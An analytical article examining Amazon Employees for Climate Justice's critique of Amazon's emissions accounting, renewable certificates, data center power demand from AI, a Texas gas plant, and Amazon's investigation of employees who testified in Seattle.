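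Amazon says its projects take two to three years to start producing after it signs a contract, and in the meantime it may buy unbundled renewable energy certificates (RECs) in line with their expected output. Pixel Envy's *Amazon Did Not Reach Its Goal of Fully Clean Electricity* quotes Kara Hurst, who leads Amazon's sustainability work, telling The New York Times, "That's what we do, buy RECs for projects that are not yet operational." Amazon says it also buys certificates when its projects generate less than it forecast.

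The numbers partly support Hurst's explanation. The projects in Amazon's portfolio when AECJ wrote would eventually generate 56,881 gigawatt-hours a year, almost one and a half times what the company used in 2022, so Amazon was clearly not buying cheap certificates instead of building new projects. But buying certificates from an existing wind farm while a new solar farm is under construction does little to cut emissions, and Amazon is claiming clean electricity for years in which its new project produced none. As long as its electricity use keeps growing, Amazon will keep signing contracts for projects that have yet to open, so it may continue to rely on certificates even if each project needs them only temporarily.

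Amazon has also challenged the idea that projects should be on the same grid as its data centers. *How we count carbon emissions from electricity matters* points out that a new solar or wind farm cuts more carbon where it replaces dirtier power. It puts the emissions of the plants that would cut their output when new supply arrives at 0.64 tons per megawatt-hour in Indiana and 0.28 in California. A project generating 100,000 megawatt-hours a year would therefore avoid 64,000 tons in Indiana but 28,000 in California. For a data center in California, AECJ's rule would favor the California project, even though it would avoid fewer emissions.

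This is a good argument, since carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from. But it holds only if the project passes the additionality test, meaning it would not have gone ahead anyway. The same reasoning applies to data centers. One that opens in Indiana causes more emissions than one in California, so a company that wants credit for building projects on dirty grids should also accept responsibility for the emissions from the power it uses there.

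Amazon's own portfolio doesn't follow the argument closely either. Its projects in Sweden and Finland, which have some of the cleanest electricity in Europe, have a combined capacity of 1,973 megawatts. That is slightly more than it has in India and almost six times what it has in Poland, and both of those countries burn a lot of coal. Exported Nordic wind power can displace fossil power in neighboring countries. But Amazon also has good commercial reasons to build where permits and land are available, and those reasons seem to have mattered at least as much as finding the dirtiest grid.

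### Studies of certificates and hourly matching

AECJ supports its case against certificates with a 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Anders Bjørn of Concordia University and colleagues. The researchers examined 115 companies with approved climate targets. From 2015 to 2019, the companies' reported electricity emissions fell fast enough to fit a path to 1.5°C of warming, but not when the researchers excluded reductions that came from certificates. They calculated that if the trend continued, 42% of the companies' promised cuts in electricity emissions would not happen in the real world.

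AECJ describes this as 42% of company *commitments* failing, which is a different claim. The calculation also assumes, based on earlier research, that buying certificates rarely leads to new generation. The study is therefore good evidence of how much companies' progress depends on certificates, but weaker evidence of whether any particular purchase leads to new generation. Amazon has no approved target of this kind, so the study does not measure Amazon's progress.

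Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University compared Amazon's preferred approach with the alternatives in a 2024 paper in the journal *Joule*. They used a computer model of which power plants investors would build and run when corporate buyers had different goals. Some buyers matched their electricity use with clean power over the year, some tried to avoid as much carbon as their use caused, and some matched their use hour by hour. In the model, annual matching and carbon matching did little to reduce long-run emissions, because the buyers mostly contracted for cheap wind and solar farms that investors would have built anyway. Hourly matching cost more but did reduce emissions, because buyers had to pay for storage and for clean power at times when both were scarce.

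These results favor AECJ's position, with two reservations. First, Google has funded the Princeton group's research on hourly matching, an approach Google had already committed to. Second, corporate contracts can add little in a model where investors build every profitable plant. Real developers often struggle to get loans without a long-term buyer, so Amazon's contracts have probably led to more new generation than the model implies. How much more is hard to say and will vary by location.

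Amazon has started buying power better suited to hourly matching. It has a contract for 1,900 megawatts of nuclear power through 2042, and 15 of its solar projects have batteries. It also says it will report what percentage of its power is carbon-free. Whether that helps settle the dispute will depend on whether Amazon calculates the percentage for each hour on each grid or, as now, for the whole year worldwide.

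### The revision of the accounting rules

AECJ had expected the Greenhouse Gas Protocol to finish revising its electricity rules in 2025, but in October of that year the Protocol published a draft for public comment. Companies would still report by both methods. Under the market-based method, they could count a certificate only if it covered power generated in the same hour as their own use, on a grid that could deliver it to them. Smaller electricity users could get exemptions. For large companies, the draft therefore adopts two of AECJ's tests but does not require additionality. The Protocol planned to publish the final standard in 2027. Amazon prepared its 2025 figures under the existing rules.

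Amazon wants the Protocol to make a different change, adding a method that measures how much carbon a project avoids. Emissions First, a coalition Amazon founded with Meta, General Motors and Salesforce, has asked for this method, and Amazon was still lobbying for it in 2025. The Protocol has treated avoided emissions separately from a company's footprint, so Amazon might eventually be able to report its Indiana solar farm's benefits alongside its electricity emissions, but not subtract them.

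AECJ warned in 2024 that Amazon and the Bezos Earth Fund were two of the Protocol's ten funders, and that this might lead to looser rules. The draft shows little sign of loosening. If the Protocol adopts something close to it, Amazon will probably find it much harder to cover all of its electricity use with certificates.

### Emissions from the products Amazon sells

AECJ also objects to how Amazon counts emissions from the products in its stores. Amazon includes the emissions from making and using a product only if it carries one of Amazon's own brands, which account for about 1% of sales. Another 39% of sales are goods that Amazon buys from manufacturers and resells, and 60% are goods that other companies sell through its site. Amazon does count emissions from its warehouses and deliveries for these goods, but when it sells another company's television, it leaves out the emissions from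 making the television and generating the electricity it will use.

AECJ says that Target and Walmart, unlike Amazon, include all the products they buy and resell in their carbon footprints, and that Walmart also includes products from third-party sellers. In 2020 Target reported a larger footprint than Amazon on about a quarter of the revenue. The comparison is crude, since much of Amazon's revenue comes from cloud services and seller fees, but it suggests that including the missing products could change Amazon's total by more than the choice of electricity accounting method does.

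Investors have made the same complaint. The shareholder advocacy group As You Sow cites guidance that retailers should count everything they sell to consumers. The guidance comes from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals. *Vote Yes* (2025), from the investment firm Green Century, asked shareholders to support a proposal that Amazon disclose all significant emissions from its retail sales.

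Amazon's general reply to *Burns Trust* was that its data are correct and its methods public, but this does not explain why it counts product emissions only for its own brands. Amazon does disclose this limit, and it has asked its largest suppliers to set climate targets and share their progress. It has a reasonable case for leaving out third-party goods, since it never owns them and may know little about their makers. That case is much weaker for the 39% that Amazon chooses, buys and resells itself, as Target does.

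## Data center electricity demand and the criticism of AI

AECJ also objects to Amazon's electricity use for a reason that would hold even if the company followed current accounting rules perfectly. A new data center needs power from the day it opens. If the local grid can't add enough wind and solar in time, the utility has to run coal and gas plants for more hours, keep old ones open longer or build new ones. A renewable energy certificate covers one megawatt-hour, while a gas plant built this decade could still be burning fuel in the 2050s.

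Amazon could reply, as it does about certificates, that clean power elsewhere can make up for a gas plant near one of its data centers. But it would have to keep paying for new clean power for as long as the plant runs.

### Virginia, Oregon and Ireland

In *Burns Trust*, AECJ supported its case with examples from three places where Amazon has many data centers. In Virginia, Dominion Energy forecast in 2023 that data centers' electricity demand would grow by 330% in 15 years. That growth would add about 75,000 gigawatt-hours to annual demand by 2038. All of Dominion's customers together used about 93,000 gigawatt-hours in 2022.

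State law requires Dominion to close its existing fossil fuel plants by 2045. But according to AECJ, the law doesn't forbid new ones, and it lets old plants stay open if closing them would threaten reliability. Every plan Dominion published in 2023 included new gas plants, with between 970 and 9,300 megawatts of capacity. Another utility was delaying the closure of coal plants in a neighboring state, in part to supply northern Virginia. Since then, state regulators have approved a 944-megawatt gas plant that Dominion proposed in Chesterfield County. Dominion has also been building a large offshore wind farm, but growing demand has made it harder for new renewable power to replace fossil fuels.

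AECJ overstates Amazon's part in this. It reports that Amazon had more than 65 data centers operating or in development in Loudoun County in 2022, or 57% of the county's total. Two pages later, it gives the same 57% as Amazon's share of data centers "within Dominion's territory", which covers much of the state. AECJ also says Amazon is driving most of the growth in demand, but a count of buildings in one county can't show that. Amazon is clearly one of the largest causes of the growth, but its share depends on how much power each company's sites use.

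The Oregon case ties Amazon much more closely to a particular utility. Umatilla Electric Cooperative is a small rural utility that used to supply mostly hydroelectric power, and Amazon is one of its largest customers. The region's dams can't produce more power for new data centers, so the cooperative has to get it elsewhere, much of it from gas. AECJ reports that the cooperative's emissions per megawatt-hour rose 543% in a decade. The percentage is so large partly because hydroelectric power emits almost nothing, which made the starting point very low. But the cooperative also sells far more electricity now, so its total emissions have grown even faster than its emissions per megawatt-hour.

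Amazon had agreed to buy power from a nearby wind farm, but AECJ calculated that this might cover as little as 4% of its electricity use in Oregon. The company also lobbied against a 2023 state bill that would have applied clean energy requirements to data centers, and the bill failed. Amazon argued that faster permits and grid connections for renewable projects would cut emissions more. That may be true, but a company confident of getting clean power in Oregon would have had less reason to oppose the bill. In 2025 Oregon passed a law meant to stop data centers from shifting costs onto other customers. It covers investor-owned utilities, not cooperatives like Umatilla, and deals more with who pays for power than with how utilities generate it.

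Data centers used 18% of Ireland's electricity in 2022, up from 14% a year earlier. AECJ estimated that Amazon owned at least 26 of the country's 82 data centers. The grid operator, EirGrid, had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin and required new sites to have generators that could run them in an emergency. AECJ praised the limits on growth, although the generators would mostly burn fossil fuels.

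Demand kept growing despite the limits because companies could still expand under existing connection agreements. By 2024 data centers' share had reached 22%, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions for new data centers. They must provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition period, cover at least 80% of their annual use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. These rules come close to meeting two of AECJ's three tests for certificates, additionality and location, but do not require the third, hourly matching.

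### The projection for AI

AECJ also tried to estimate in 2024 how much electricity Amazon's AI servers would need. It started with a peer-reviewed estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, and that those servers would use at least 85,400 gigawatt-hours a year. That works out to 6.5 kilowatts per server, running all the time. AECJ then assumed that Amazon's share of AI servers would equal its share of the cloud market, about 31%:

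- 31% of 1.5 million servers is 465,000 servers a year.
- 31% of 85,400 gigawatt-hours is about 26,500 gigawatt-hours a year.

Amazon used 38,725 gigawatt-hours in 2022 for everything it did, so these servers would add nearly 70%.

The method is crude because Amazon designs many of its own AI chips and its share of cloud revenue is a poor guide to how many servers it will install. But AECJ counted only one year of new servers. If Amazon installed 465,000 a year and used each for four years, the total would eventually be four times as high.

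AECJ's projection still looks roughly right in scale. Using 26,500 gigawatt-hours in a year takes a constant supply of about 3 gigawatts. Amazon says it added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025. A year of building at that pace would add more than 4.8 gigawatts, which would use roughly as much electricity as AECJ projected even if it ran well below its maximum.

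Amazon's location-based electricity emissions are consistent with this, having risen 71% from 2022 to 2025. If the grids Amazon uses were about as dirty in both years, its electricity use would also have risen by around 71%, or about 27,000 gigawatt-hours, to some 66,000. That increase would include ordinary cloud computing, warehouses and electric vans as well as AI. If the grids have become cleaner, the estimate is too low.

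### Amazon's emissions since 2019

In *Burns Trust*, AECJ wrote that Amazon's annual emissions had grown 40% since 2019. In its 2025 open letter the figure was "roughly 35%". Both were reasonable when AECJ published them, but they describe different years, and Amazon has since revised its figures:

| Year | First reported (million tons) | Latest figure (million tons) | Latest figure compared with 2019 |
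|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71.27 | 65.37 | +28% |
| 2023 | 68.82 | 65.28 | +28% |
| 2024 | 68.25 | 69.55 | +36% |
| 2025 | 80.85 | 80.85 | +58% |

The 58% comes from Trellis, a sustainability news site, and implies that Amazon emitted about 51.2 million tons in 2019. The 40% is the difference between that total and the original figure for 2022. The 35% fits 2024, although the letter cites *Burns Trust*, which was published too early to include that year.

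Halverson's *Amazon's carbon emissions jump as AI push tests company's climate pledge*, in The Seattle Times, reported that Amazon's emissions rose 6% in 2024. Amazon had compared its 2024 total with a revised 2023 total of 64.38 million tons. Compared with the 2023 total it first reported, emissions fell slightly. By the latest figures, emissions rose 6.5% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. AECJ's 35% is therefore out of date, and the current number is much worse for Amazon.

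By Amazon's count, supply chain emissions, which include those from the concrete and steel in new buildings, accounted for about 10 million of the 11.3 million tons it added in 2025. They rose 20% and make up 76% of the footprint. Emissions from purchased electricity rose faster, by 34%, but from a base that certificates had already reduced to a small amount. Even fully resolving the dispute over renewable energy would therefore leave Amazon with large and growing emissions from building data centers.

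### Amazon's reply

Amazon denies that it has given up on its climate goals. In response to the open letter, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was investing in carbon-free energy, citing two agreements on advanced nuclear power and more than 600 renewable projects. In an interview the following July, Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, acknowledged that the rise in emissions was "not going to be a one-year story" and said there wasn't enough clean power available because permits and grid connections were slow. But she said Amazon was "absolutely gunning towards" net zero in 2040 (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*).

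Amazon would have to cut its emissions by an average of 5.4 million tons a year, less whatever it offsets, to get from 80.85 million tons to zero in 15 years. In 2025 its emissions rose by twice that amount. Amazon says it expected emissions to rise before they fell, which is plausible for a company replacing its vans and power supply. AECJ complains that Amazon has set almost no public targets between now and 2040, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a rise was planned or is a failure.

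Advanced reactors could eventually provide the constant, carbon-free power that data centers need, but they are unlikely to supply much of it before the 2030s. Amazon is already adding more than a gigawatt in a single quarter.

Amazon also points to its data centers' efficiency. For each unit of electricity that its computers use, its data centers use another 0.14 for cooling and other overhead. The average is 0.25 for public clouds and 0.63 for companies' own data centers. Moving a company's existing work to AWS therefore probably saves electricity. But much of the demand for AI is for work that no computer did before, so it doesn't replace work in a less efficient data center. Overhead is now only about 12% of the electricity Amazon's data centers use, which limits how much more electricity Amazon can save by reducing it.

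Better chips can save more electricity. Amazon says its Trainium3 chip produces more than five times as much AI output per megawatt as the previous version. If demand for output grows by more than that, total electricity use still rises. Amazon's emissions have followed this pattern since 2019. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell 38%, but revenue grew 156%, so total emissions rose 58%, as the table shows.

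### The 2025 open letter

In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon workers signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, which combined the group's climate complaints with employees' worries about AI and accused the company of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI". The signers included senior engineers, product leaders and warehouse workers, according to HR Grapevine (2025). IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Push Under Fire as Staff Warn of Job Losses* reported that they also asked for a group of non-managers with a real say over how Amazon uses AI and carries out AI-related layoffs, and for a ban on AI products that enable violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

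On energy, the letter demands that Amazon run all its data centers on additional, local renewable power around the clock. AECJ had applied the same three tests to certificates a year earlier. As a condition for AI, the tests require a company to delay a data center until the power is ready, rather than just publish a less favorable figure in its accounts. *Burns Trust* had already asked Amazon to restrict data center growth until local renewables caught up, so the letter applied an existing demand to AI.

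A data center that draws a constant 100 megawatts could match its annual electricity use with about 400 megawatts of solar panels in a sunny place, where panels produce around a quarter of their maximum output on average. To run on solar power through a 14-hour winter night, it would also need about 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries and more panels to charge them. It would need some other source for cloudy weeks. Wind power would help, but it would rarely be enough by itself.

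Nuclear power would make the condition much easier to meet, but it isn't renewable. IBTimes UK said the demand was for "clean energy", which usually includes nuclear. If AECJ means "renewable" literally, Amazon's reactors would not count, even though they could address the group's underlying concern about fossil fuels better than solar panels in another state.

### The gas plant in Texas

Nine months after the letter, Amazon confirmed that it would power a new AI data center campus in Pecos County, Texas, with its own supply of natural gas. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, linked Amazon to the project by comparing the company's construction permits with satellite images. The plant, GW Ranch, could have up to 7.65 gigawatts of capacity, more than any gas plant now operating in the United States, and would initially be disconnected from the Texas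 grid. Thomas reported that Amazon had previously run all its data centers on grid power.

The state permit allows GW Ranch to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Power plants rarely emit as much as their permits allow, and GW Ranch describes its normal output as 5 gigawatts. If emissions fell in proportion, they would be roughly 20 million tons a year, still about as much as the location-based emissions from all the electricity Amazon used in 2025.

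The gas plant that a developer is building in Texas to supply Amazon is the best evidence so far for AECJ's central claim. The link to Amazon is more direct than in Virginia, where AECJ has to infer which power plants stay open because of data centers and how much of that is due to Amazon. Amazon could still report that it matches 100% of its electricity with renewable energy if it backed enough wind and solar projects elsewhere, because its formula compares worldwide totals.

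Amazon defended the plant mainly on cost. It told BNN Bloomberg (*Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres*, 2026) that on-site power "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families" and that the campus was designed to move to the grid when a connection became available. It also said it was exploring solar power and batteries for the site and had backed nearly 10 gigawatts of carbon-free projects in Texas. Keeping the campus off the grid protects other customers from paying for new power lines, but the campus can't use the state's abundant wind and solar power until it connects.

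Much of the plant has not been built yet. In *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, the campaign group Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon expects the first gigawatt in 2027 and about 5 gigawatts by 2031, which would leave time to replace later phases with cleaner sources. Amazon has also confirmed that it is in talks with the developers of a 4.5-gigawatt gas plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania.

### The Seattle testimony and the investigation

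By the summer of 2026, AECJ members were asking governments to impose limits that Amazon would not adopt itself. In June, Seattle's city council was considering a one-year pause on large new data centers. Moon (2026) reports in *Amazon is investigating three employees who spoke out* that members of the group spoke in favor of regulation and urged the council to require renewable energy and labor protections. The council approved the pause unanimously on June 9.

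Seattle is a small part of Amazon's data center business, so the pause probably costs the company little. Fossil fuels may still be a relevant concern there, even though the city gets most of its electricity from dams. Umatilla Electric also relied on dams until its data centers needed more electricity than the dams could supply.

The day after the vote, Amazon's human resources staff called three of the engineers who had testified, Darius Irani, Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand, into separate meetings and told them they were under investigation. The New York Times reported that five employees had testified, at several hearings before the council and two of its committees, though some accounts mention only these three. Amazon is not known to have investigated the other two.

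On June 18 the three engineers filed a complaint with Seattle's Office for Civil Rights, accusing Amazon of violating a city law that forbids employers to discriminate against workers for their political beliefs. The case of the two members Amazon dismissed in 2020 was based instead on federal protections for workers who organize.

Amazon said it respected employees' right to express personal views, but they could not speak for the company without approval. It was investigating whether the engineers had appeared to speak for it. According to Baxtel, a data center news site, the engineers' lawyers replied that they had testified as private citizens, outside working hours, without mentioning their jobs at Amazon or sharing company information. At least one of them did introduce himself as a member of AECJ, whose name makes it obvious where he works. Still, naming your employer is not the same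 as speaking for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have mistaken criticism of Amazon's data center plans for the company's official position.

The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon warned the employees that they could be dismissed. Carrier Management (2026), citing the lawyers' letter, reported that Amazon told all three the investigation could lead to discipline. The complaint says Amazon told one of them that discipline could include dismissal. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a CNBC report, quoted a spokesperson who denied that Amazon planned to dismiss them or that anyone had told them it might.

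The Financial Times mentioned the complaint again on November 22 but reported no ruling. In that article, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Rafe Rosner-Uddin (2026) wrote that AECJ had more than 1,000 members and had grown in recent months as office workers worried about losing their jobs to AI. Some members had been handing out leaflets in Seattle to recruit more. Eliza Pan, now the group's co-director, called for laws to hold technology companies responsible for the consequences of AI, and members hoped Democratic gains in the midterm elections would help.

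Amazon has made some concessions to communities where it builds data centers. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, promised them more than $1 billion over five years, and the company said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials. Amazon's capital spending for 2026 was expected to be about $220 billion, most of it for data centers. The 2025 letter had protested a plan to spend $150 billion, which was expected to be spread over 15 years.

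Local voters may have more power than Amazon's employees over that spending. In November, Ohio voters approved 21 local measures to limit the size and electricity use of new data centers, according to *More Than 1,000 Amazon Workers Are Campaigning to Slow Its AI Data-Centre* (Faisal, 2026). The measures affect three Amazon projects, with about $17 billion of planned investment and 1.8 gigawatts of capacity.
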